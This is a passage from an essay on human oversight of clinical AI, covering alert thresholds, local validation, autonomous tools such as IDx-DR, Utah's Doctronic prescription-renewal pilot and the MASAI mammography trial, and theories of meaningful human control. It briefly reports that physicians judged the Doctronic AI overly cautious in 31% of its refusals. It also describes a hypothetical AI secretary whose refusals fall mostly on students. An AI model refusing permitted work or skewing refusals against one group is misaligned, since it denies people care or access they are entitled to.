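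The hospital or the manufacturer also has to set a threshold. Suppose a hospital runs an alert on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 (2%) have the condition it is meant to detect. At a low threshold, the tool has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the patients who have the condition, and a *specificity* of 80%, meaning it correctly leaves 80% of the others unflagged. It flags 180 of the 200 and misses 20, and it raises 1,960 false alarms among the other 9,800. At a higher threshold, the sensitivity falls to 70% and the specificity rises to 95%.

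| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Patients with the condition missed | 20 | 60 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 490 |
| Total alerts | 2,140 | 630 |

About 8% of alerts are correct at the low threshold, compared with about 22% at the high one. If each alert takes five minutes to check, staff spend about 178 hours on them at the low threshold and 53 at the high one. The low threshold finds 40 more patients but produces 1,470 more false alarms. Whoever chooses it has decided, knowingly or not, that finding one more patient is worth about 37 more false alarms.

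Whoever chose the alert threshold did so before any clinician acted, and no clinician can reverse that choice by judging alerts well. A doctor who judges every alert perfectly will confirm 180 cases at the low threshold and 140 at the high one. At the high threshold, the other 40 patients trigger no alert, so they depend on a clinician noticing the illness unaided. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) describes design choices of this kind as de facto medical regulation. Lawton and colleagues want companies to tell clinicians where the thresholds lie, which would at least let a doctor judge how reassuring the absence of an alert is.

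The example also shows why the people who set the threshold need to know how clinicians will respond to it. Suppose staff grow so used to false alarms at the low threshold that they dismiss a quarter of the true alerts. They would then act on 135 cases, fewer than the 140 they would have found at the high threshold if they had read every alert properly.

Another choice is when the tool should withhold its output. A blank screen is ambiguous, because it could mean that the tool rated the patient as low risk or that it never assessed her. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a 2026 review, lists the target population, required inputs and contraindications among the things clinicians need to know about a tool, and recommends that the interface make uncertainty and poor data visible. If developers have tested a tool only on adults, it should give no score for a 14-year-old, and the screen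 should show that it has not assessed the patient. If the tool withholds its output for 5% of the 10,000 patients, the hospital has to plan for staff to assess 500 people without it.

Finally, the hospital must decide who may change any of these choices. The neurology review proposes that developers be accountable for controlling updates and institutions for local validation, and that they agree on this before deployment. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* explains that doctors can't carry this responsibility alone because they can't inspect the training data, modify an update or independently detect a change in the patient population. In practice, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 held more than one group or official accountable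 for evaluating it. Having several evaluators may help, but somebody still needs the authority to approve a new threshold.

Raising the threshold in the example from low to high would leave 40 more patients without an alert, so it seems reasonable to require a written reason and a new round of tests. Green's requirement of public approval would go further. City departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must publish a report and get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A hospital could similarly publish its thresholds and include patients on the committee that sets them, so that people like Ruth have a say in how many false alarms to accept to avoid a missed cancer.

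### Patients the tests did not cover

Some patients will differ from everyone a tool was tested on, however careful the tests. Suppose a hospital validates a tool on 10,000 patients, 20 of whom have had an organ transplant, and the tool gets all 20 right. Even a tool that fails one transplant patient in ten would get 20 in a row right about 12% of the time. The test may include nobody with some rarer combinations of illness. A doctor who knows that a patient is unusual can take this into account immediately.

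Supporters of this view can reply that they never wanted to remove the doctor's knowledge. In the short term, Price proposes giving clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and support, instead of asking them to guard against everything. One such role could be to recognise patients the tool wasn't designed for. The hospital could also have the tool withhold its output for groups that were too small to test. The reply is sensible, but it leaves some control at the bedside, because nobody can list in advance every way a patient might be unusual. It also relies on doctors to notice these patients, even though the view began from the worry that doctors often fail to notice problems.

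A harder problem is that biased data can make a model look better than it is for the groups that the bias affects, as *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* warns. Suppose 100 people in a minority group have a disease, but their doctors have diagnosed only 60 of them. A tool trained on similar records flags 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40. Its sensitivity is 90% when judged against the records but actually 54%, and testing on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal the difference. Developers don't always supply the information that might raise suspicion. According to The Regulatory Review, fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. But relying on the clinician doesn't solve this, since doctors who miss the disease in these patients are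 unlikely to notice that the tool misses it too.

### Hospitals that cannot afford the tests

Local validation takes money, data and staff. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% evaluated most or all of them. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. These percentages are self-reported, come from the roughly half of surveyed hospitals that responded, and don't measure the quality of the evaluations. Larger hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were more likely to evaluate locally. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, researchers who conducted an earlier study suggested that some hospitals skip robust testing because it is expensive, they lack the technical capacity or they believe nobody requires it.

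The hospitals least able to test AI tools also depend most on tools developed elsewhere. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025, and that members of a hospital system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to develop their own predictive models. Tools developed elsewhere may also be a worse fit, since Price (2022), in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI*, expects AI to behave differently in poorly resourced settings than in the well-resourced hospitals that develop it.

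Money alone wouldn't solve the problem, because small hospitals have too few cases. *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk* tested one model at 45 US hospitals. The model beat the standard method at most of them, but its performance appeared more variable at smaller hospitals with fewer operations. Some of that variation may reflect small samples. If a hospital has 1,000 suitable patients a year and 2% have the condition, it can test a tool on only 20 cases a year. A tool that finds 18 of them has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. After a year of testing, the hospital can't rule out that the tool misses three in ten patients with the condition.

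The usual reply is to share the work of testing. Price points to national accreditation laboratories, and he wants policymakers, academic centres and non-governmental organisations to develop standards that hospitals without Harvard's resources can use. Pooling cases would give far more reliable estimates than a single small hospital could produce, but it might miss a fault that arises from one hospital's scanner, which local testing is meant to catch. Defenders of the view can add that poorly funded hospitals also have the most rushed clinicians, so a hospital that can't test a tool is unlikely to have doctors with time to catch its errors.

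Green and Price would probably disagree about what such a hospital should do. Green's default is to leave an algorithm out of human decisions until there is evidence that it improves them. Price worries about patients who have no specialist to turn to, and for them the relevant comparison is with the care they get now. Even at the high threshold, the tool finds 140 of the 200 people who have the condition. If nobody would otherwise look for it, all 200 go undiagnosed while the hospital waits for proof. But the figure of 140 assumes that the tool works as well there as it did where its developers tested it, and the hospital has no way to check.

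## The view that some AI decisions need checking only afterwards

Supporters of checking afterwards think that requiring review beforehand sometimes leaves patients worse off, as in Price's example of the town with no ophthalmologist. They accept that a tool needs testing before use, but once it has passed, they would let some of its recommendations take effect at once and have people look for mistakes later. Some would do so even in a hospital full of specialists, because they expect review by the specialists to make the results worse.

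### The case for leaving the doctor out

The *Medical Economics* report on physicians dragging down AI covered an essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* In it, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) answer the physician Robert Wachter, who expects doctors aided by AI to give the best care and calls care by AI alone medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues expect AI alone to give the best care in the cognitive parts of medicine.

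They reviewed research published since January 2024 and concluded that language models rival or outperform doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics describes some of the studies they cite. In one, physicians assessed 159 simulated consultations and rated the AI favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaint, against 50% for doctors. In another, a model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

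Emanuel and colleagues then argue that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors working with AI, and they cite pooled experiments in support. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor can't tell which answers belong to the other 5%, most overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors lose practice, and predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work by 2030. They compare this to chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017.

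The argument depends on the AI being consistently better, not just better on average. Suppose a tool beats doctors overall but does worse with transplant patients. A doctor who reviews every case may make some of the AI's good answers worse, but one who sees only the transplant patients will improve the results. So the argument supports dividing patients between AI and doctors at least as well as it supports leaving doctors out. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

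In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that strengthens the claim about diagnosis. Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), starts with a little information about a case, asks questions, orders tests and decides when it has enough information to make a diagnosis. Generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in the same way. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it was right 80% of the time, against 47%. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that it also chose tests with a lower estimated cost.

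Access to reference materials may affect the comparison a good deal. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported an earlier result in which MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate, but those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In the 2026 study, the AI's rate on the hard cases was a little over twice the physicians'. A hospital would also send many such patients to a specialist, so comparing the AI with generalists is fair for a first consultation but favours the AI in a teaching hospital. Even so, the AI's lead on ordinary emergency cases, 80% to 47%, is large. The AI still gets the diagnosis wrong for one patient in five, and if no doctor looks at the case first, somebody has to find those patients later.

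### When a later check can replace an earlier one

If no one reviews an AI recommendation before it is acted on, a later check has to find any error early enough to help. This is realistic only for certain decisions.

The task has to be narrow. Developers can test a tool that gives one of two answers on several hundred patients and learn how often each answer is wrong. They can't do this for a tool that might propose any treatment for any illness, because most of the possible errors will never come up in the test.

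The outcome also has to be measurable. A patient with a missed cancer may not find out for two years, and a patient who had a needless operation may never find out. When nobody can observe the outcome, reviewers usually ask instead whether a doctor agrees with the AI. This is a poor test if the AI is expected to be better than the doctor, because some of the disagreements will be the doctor's mistakes.

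The harm also has to be reversible, or at least slow enough for the check to come in time. Ruth Hallam would lose an afternoon to an unnecessary referral, but nobody can undo an unnecessary lung biopsy. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Chest pain has many causes, and some kill within hours, so it fails both this condition and the first one. Whyte's example is a good reason not to start with chest pain in the emergency room, but it doesn't count against automatic decisions elsewhere.

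Any tool will be worse for some patients, so it needs a way to pass them to a person, and patients and staff need a way to ask for one. Finally, someone has to accept responsibility. With a clinician in the loop, at least one person has the job of noticing errors. Without one, a company or hospital has to pay for the later checks, act on what they find and compensate patients. Parsons and Rodman's objection that AI has nothing to lose is weaker against a company, which can lose money and permission to operate, though nobody from the company will have to explain to Ruth in person what happened.

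Doctors mostly reject checking AI decisions only afterwards, even for routine decisions. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations and none thought AI should manage routine decisions without oversight. This is good evidence that doctors will resist such systems, but it doesn't show how the systems affect patients.

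### An eye test that gives its own result

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can threaten a patient's sight before they notice any symptoms. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, the first device to screen for it without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph both eyes and upload the pictures. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another test in 12 months, unless the pictures are too poor to produce a result.

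Before the result, people exercise control almost entirely through the setup. The FDA authorised the device for a specified camera and for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the clinic has to keep to those limits. After the result, a specialist examines everyone the software refers and can catch a false alarm before treating anyone, but nobody examines the people it does not refer.

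Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the device on 900 people at 10 primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes it. Judged against an independent centre's grading of more detailed images, the device had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, both above the targets set beforehand. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 people screened had the disease, the device would refer 87 of them and about 84 healthy people, and would send the other 13 people with the disease home for a year.

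The device meets most of the conditions well. It answers one question, it passes unclear cases to people, and its errors can be measured, at least in a trial. In ordinary use, a clinic learns about the 84 false alarms because a specialist sees them, but it doesn't learn about the 13 misses. The main safeguard for those 13 people is therefore the next annual test. This is reasonable because retinopathy usually develops slowly, but some people's disease moves faster, some people don't come back, and lost sight may not return. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, 2020) argues that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for harm when clinics use it as intended.

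### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay $4 to renew a prescription through Doctronic, a company whose AI interviews patients. State and federal law technically don't allow an AI to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

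The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the rules for renewing prescriptions with Doctronic's software. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a prescription database for anything more recent, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, changes in health and overdue laboratory tests. If it finds nothing wrong, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change the treatment or renew a controlled drug. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for one at any time.

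Physician review shrinks as cases accumulate:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review before the renewal is sent | Physician review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal | None required |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Escalated cases only | Every renewal |
| 3 | All later patients | Escalated cases only | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts of the phases disagree. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says the first 250 requests and the next 1,000 are counted separately for each group of medicines, which would keep physicians involved for longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says only 10% of cases are checked in the second phase, a much weaker safeguard than the agreement's review of all 1,000. The state can amend the plan in writing, and the version it follows affects how many requests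 physicians review.

The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate. Doctronic has quoted the 97% as its rate of agreement with doctors, but 91% is the better measure of how often one ordinary reviewer would agree, because the company seeks a second opinion only after a disagreement, which can only raise the figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. They thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

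At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal in 720 of 1,000 cases, and about 22 of those recommendations would satisfy neither physician. In the first phase, a physician can stop all 22. In the third phase, a random sample of 5–10% would include one or two of them. The state could use the sample to estimate roughly how often the AI goes wrong, but it would not identify most of the affected patients.

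The AI has completed few requests, fewer than 600 of 2,317 between January and September, according to data from Doctronic to the state that Nonalgorithmic cites. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside security test had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Undated slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* describe changes since the launch, including outside validation of the data, clearer terms on liability, stricter requirements for continuity of care and the removal of one drug from the list.

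In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. This is a fair defence of the first phase but not of the later ones, which are the point of the pilot, because physicians will no longer be reviewing every renewal.

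Doctronic and Public Citizen disagree about whether a renewal is a narrow task. Doctronic calls it routine work that doctors often do without speaking to the patient. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that a renewal often requires judgement about whether the patient's condition has changed or a laboratory test is overdue. The AI asks about both, but it mostly has to rely on the patient's answers. Measuring outcomes is harder still. The pilot's main safety measure is agreement with physicians, and the doctor who first prescribed the drug may never learn that the AI renewed it. Doctronic relies on patients to tell that doctor, though it updates the shared medication history, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

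Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on the drug. The agreement's original list of about 190 medicines includes cetirizine for hay fever, which a patient can stop taking, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide for abnormal heart rhythms. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause a bleed within days, and wrongly refusing one can leave a patient unprotected against a stroke. Checking a monthly sample would come too late to prevent either harm. The view would be easier to defend if the later phases began with the hay fever tablets and some of the other drugs stayed in the first phase permanently.

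Utah's arrangement handles responsibility better. Doctronic is fully responsible for running the system, patients keep their right to sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. IT Brief UK reports that the company has also bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI.

Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. But in November it published a draft law under which sampling outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, would not count as meaningful review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that systems could act before a clinician's review only under a temporary agreement with the state,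 with regular audits. Whoever controls such a system would be liable for malpractice as a health care provider is.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

Breast screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score and, on higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist always looked at a woman's mammogram before she got a result, but nobody reviewed the AI's decision that one radiologist was enough.

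In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Screening found 338 cancers in that group and 262 in the other, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

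Detecting more cancers could mean that screening is better, or that it is finding cancers that would never have done any harm. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, counted them over two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group (1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women), a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This is good evidence that AI-supported reading is not much worse than double reading, which is what the trial set out to test, but the trial can't show that AI support prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

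AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may never have caused harm, and many would presumably have been found at a later screening, though finding those earlier may still help.

MASAI meets the conditions better than Utah's pilot. The AI's decision is narrow, the radiologist who reads the scan can still recall the woman, and a radiologist and a screening programme are accountable for the result. The outcome is measurable, though measuring it took two years. A missed cancer can't be reversed, but the remaining radiologist makes a miss less likely. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the trial supports removing one of two human readers but can't show what would happen if a hospital removed both.

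### From simulated patients to real ones

MAI-DxO has no comparable evidence from patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a paper in *Nature Medicine*, compares physicians and AI across recent studies in its supplement. It cautions that most of these studies use simulated or written cases and don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Real patients, unlike simulated ones, may forget a symptom, miss a scan or stop taking their tablets, and a correct diagnosis doesn't help them if nobody acts on it. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji draws a similar caution from decades of work on improving the quality of care. Such work traditionally looks at how care is organised, what clinicians do and what happens to patients, and a diagnostic score measures only part of what clinicians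 do.

Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, but reply that the rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone in real clinics. It is somewhat unfair to refuse to allow unsupervised AI until it has a record of unsupervised use. They can also cite trials with real patients. In one from 2023, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. Results in insulin dosing, eye screening and mammography suggest that AI can perform well outside simulations. But these are narrow tasks, and success at them is little evidence that a system can diagnose an unfamiliar patient.

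After simulation, and before letting the AI act, hospitals can run it silently on real patients, keeping its answers from the doctors and comparing them later with what the patients turned out to have. This would expose many errors at no risk to anyone. It works less well for a system like MAI-DxO, which chooses its own questions and tests, because nobody will know the result of a scan that the AI chose but the doctor never ordered. To find out, a hospital would eventually have to let the AI order the scan. It could begin as Utah did, with a physician approving each order first.

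## The view that control means the system answers to human reasons

The fourth view holds that human control depends on whether a patient's care would change if there were a good reason to change it, and whether somebody understands the system well enough to answer for it. A physician who approves every scan an AI orders can stop any of them, but by this standard that alone doesn't show that the physician controls what happens to patients. A hospital could put an override button on every screen and still not meet these conditions. It could also meet them without anyone watching the system.

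The idea comes from debates about weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" over these weapons without agreeing on what the term meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition that they also meant for other fields, including healthcare. They pointed out that a person can be in the loop and only press a button whenever a light comes on.

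They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people need *guidance control* over an action to be responsible for it. Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of situations the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them from going outside to help an injured stranger sees the reason but can't act on it. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out processes produced by brainwashing.

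The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains that guidance control doesn't require *regulative control*, the power to bring about a different outcome. Suppose a learner driver turns left, and an instructor with dual controls would have forced the car left if the learner had tried to go right. The learner still steered the car, even though it would have gone left whatever she did.

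### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the two parts into two conditions, and a system must meet both. The first, *tracking*, requires a decision-making system to demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software lies between the people and the outcome. The system here includes the clinicians and the hospital's rules as well as the software.

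Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the test for tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only when the person would hold it if it were true and wouldn't if it were false. An image reader tracks growth in Ruth Hallam's nodule if it would report growth had the nodule grown, and wouldn't otherwise. This resembles sensitivity and specificity, but it has to hold in unfamiliar conditions too. They describe a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on the photographs it was given, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The pneumonia detector that failed outside its original hospital had the same fault. The system must track both the facts and what people have reason to do about them.

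The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. A person can be responsible for harm without being in control when it happens. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car but is responsible for having chosen to drink.

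Suppose again that Ruth's nodule really has grown, that her emphysema makes a biopsy riskier, and that she would rather have another scan in three months. At one hospital, software drafts a biopsy order for every nodule that has grown, and a chest physician can cancel it. The software ignores emphysema and patients' wishes. The physician has forty orders to sign before lunch, and each cancellation needs a written explanation, so nearly all the orders go through. Ruth would have had the same order if her lungs were healthy and she wanted a biopsy. The physician can override the recommendation, but the system doesn't track Ruth's reasons.

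At a second hospital, the software follows rules that chest physicians and patients wrote for these cases. It checks Ruth's record for lung disease, sets out the options, asks which she prefers and books a scan in three months. It would have booked a biopsy if her lungs had been healthy and she had wanted one. The system tracks her reasons even though nobody intervenes. Tracing also holds if the physician in charge of the rules knows that the software sometimes compares the wrong nodules, and accepts that patients may blame her for the result. Tracing fails if only the manufacturer's engineers know about these mismatches and they assume that the hospital must answer for them.

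The second hospital's rules work only for reasons that somebody anticipated. Ruth might want to wait because her sister died after a biopsy, or because she has misunderstood what a biopsy is. A physician with time to talk to her could respond to either reason. Doctors may be the part of the system that responds best to unusual reasons, so the view doesn't favour removing them. But it implies that a doctor without time to hear those reasons adds little control.

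Some writers use "meaningful control" to mean something closer to the power to intervene. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) says it requires people to track the system's behaviour and intervene in it. The paper suggests an undo function for doses logged by software, and explicit confirmation before rare or high-risk actions. These protections are sensible, but Ruth's first hospital already asks for confirmation.

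### Reasons that no single case reveals

A system can respond well to the reasons in each case and still neglect wider ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *proximal* reasons, which bear directly on an action, from *distal* ones, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. In its example, an AI secretary declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is defensible because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students, whose requests tend to come at short notice, even though the head of the group is committed to teaching them.

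Software that fills cancelled biopsy appointments could go wrong in the same way. If it always offers the slot to whoever can arrive soonest, each choice is reasonable, but over the year, people who live far from the hospital wait longer. A clinician who approves the bookings one at a time may never notice. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write down beforehand what the system is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must call a human. That person then inspects the pattern of results and revises the instructions. This combines ex-ante and ex-post control, and they want it to supplement intervention in individual cases.

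### A pain score that doctors are free to ignore

Medical writers have adapted the idea in several ways. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) attributes three requirements to an early account by Braun and colleagues. A human must be legally accountable for the AI's decisions, people must have a say in how others use their data, and clinicians must be able to decide when to defer to a recommendation. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio object that the account gives no concrete way to find out whether the clinicians using a particular tool really control it.

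The literature that Hille and colleagues reviewed is uneven in how it covers enabling, exercising and evaluating control. It mentions designers most often as the people who enable control, and it identifies clinicians as exercising control 25 times and patients 5 times. It contains almost nothing about who should evaluate control, apart from two mentions of government authorities. Only 8 of the 42 publications mention tracking and tracing. Hille and colleagues also warn of a "labelling gap", in which people treat "under meaningful human control" as a seal of approval, although a hospital may control a system and still be wrong to use it.

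Pozzi and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to NarxCare, American software that scores a patient's risk of opioid addiction or misuse. Doctors and pharmacists see the score in the patient's record. The doctor can override it when deciding whether to prescribe, but has a strong incentive not to. According to the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, whose work they draw on, a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score may face legal liability or even lose their licence.

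Nobody outside the company knows everything that goes into the score. Oliva reports that it reflects whether patients have a criminal record or have experienced sexual assault, and how far they travel to a doctor or pharmacy, which penalises people in rural areas. In one study that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for opioids had cancer. A hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of her high score, without letting her explain her situation. It later emerged that the score had counted her pet's medication as hers.

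Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways in which what patients know can fail to inform a clinical decision. Clinicians may treat patients as sources of data rather than as people who can explain it (the *objectification constraint*). Patients whom doctors repeatedly disbelieve can lose confidence in their ability to describe their own illness (the *capacity constraint*). Some patients could explain but don't, because they expect nobody to take them seriously (the *self-silencing constraint*). Better training data wouldn't solve these problems, because often only the patient knows the reason behind the data, such as why they drove two hours to a pharmacy.

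Clinicians' knowledge can be excluded too. A doctor who is confident that a patient needs the drug may still follow the score for fear of prosecution. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio add that the people running such a system may count a fall in prescriptions as success, even if patients who lose their medication turn to illegal drugs.

In one study, clinicians who used prescription monitoring programmes said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. This supports the claim that patients' own accounts carry little weight. The evidence is weaker for the claim that patients silence themselves because of the score, which is mostly an inference from research on other medical encounters. The paper also accepts that testimony matters less in radiology. Someone can measure Ruth's nodule without hearing much from her, but needs to hear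 more before deciding on a biopsy.

### What the person in charge needs

Tracking is a test of the whole arrangement. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus instead on the person overseeing the AI. They identify four conditions that this person needs in order to reduce risk, and they consider these more practical than the list in Article 14 of the AI Act.

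| Condition | What the overseer needs | How Ruth's physician could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant difference | The cancellation arrives after the biopsy |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and how to reduce it | The order doesn't mention her emphysema |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | The physician is too exhausted to concentrate |
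| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risk, with due regard to other interests | The physician mainly wants to clear the list |

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and that an effective overseer is someone who has this responsibility and fitting intentions. If so, a hospital that gives its physicians no time to understand the orders they sign can't also hold them morally responsible for the errors, though legal responsibility is a separate matter.

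They also warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The NarxCare override is not quite a pseudo-option, because a doctor who prescribes changes what happens. On their account, the problem is more with the doctor's intentions. They note that having to justify their actions can make people more careful, but can also stop them from overriding an output when they expect to have trouble explaining why. So a doctor may meet the condition of causal power and still not be a safeguard.

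### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but don't specify whose. They allow that the relevant people may be designers or legislators, and that a system under meaningful control may serve bad ends. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it. By that standard, NarxCare might be under the meaningful control of officials who wanted, and got, fewer opioid prescriptions.

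Pozzi and Santoni de Sio would reject this conclusion. They argue that lawmakers can't account for what happens between a particular doctor and patient, so physicians must have control as well. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about what medicine is for. The tracking test doesn't supply that judgement, so two people could agree on every fact about NarxCare and still disagree about whether it passes.

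Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out an ambiguity about which reasons a system should track. As Baum and colleagues explain, the choice is between *motivating* reasons, which are the considerations people think they are acting on, and *normative* reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not anyone acts on them. Veluwenkamp chooses normative reasons. This helps with the pain score, since fear of prosecution may move a doctor without being a good reason to leave a patient in pain. But if relieving pain is a reason for everyone, a system that tracks it could be under anyone's control.

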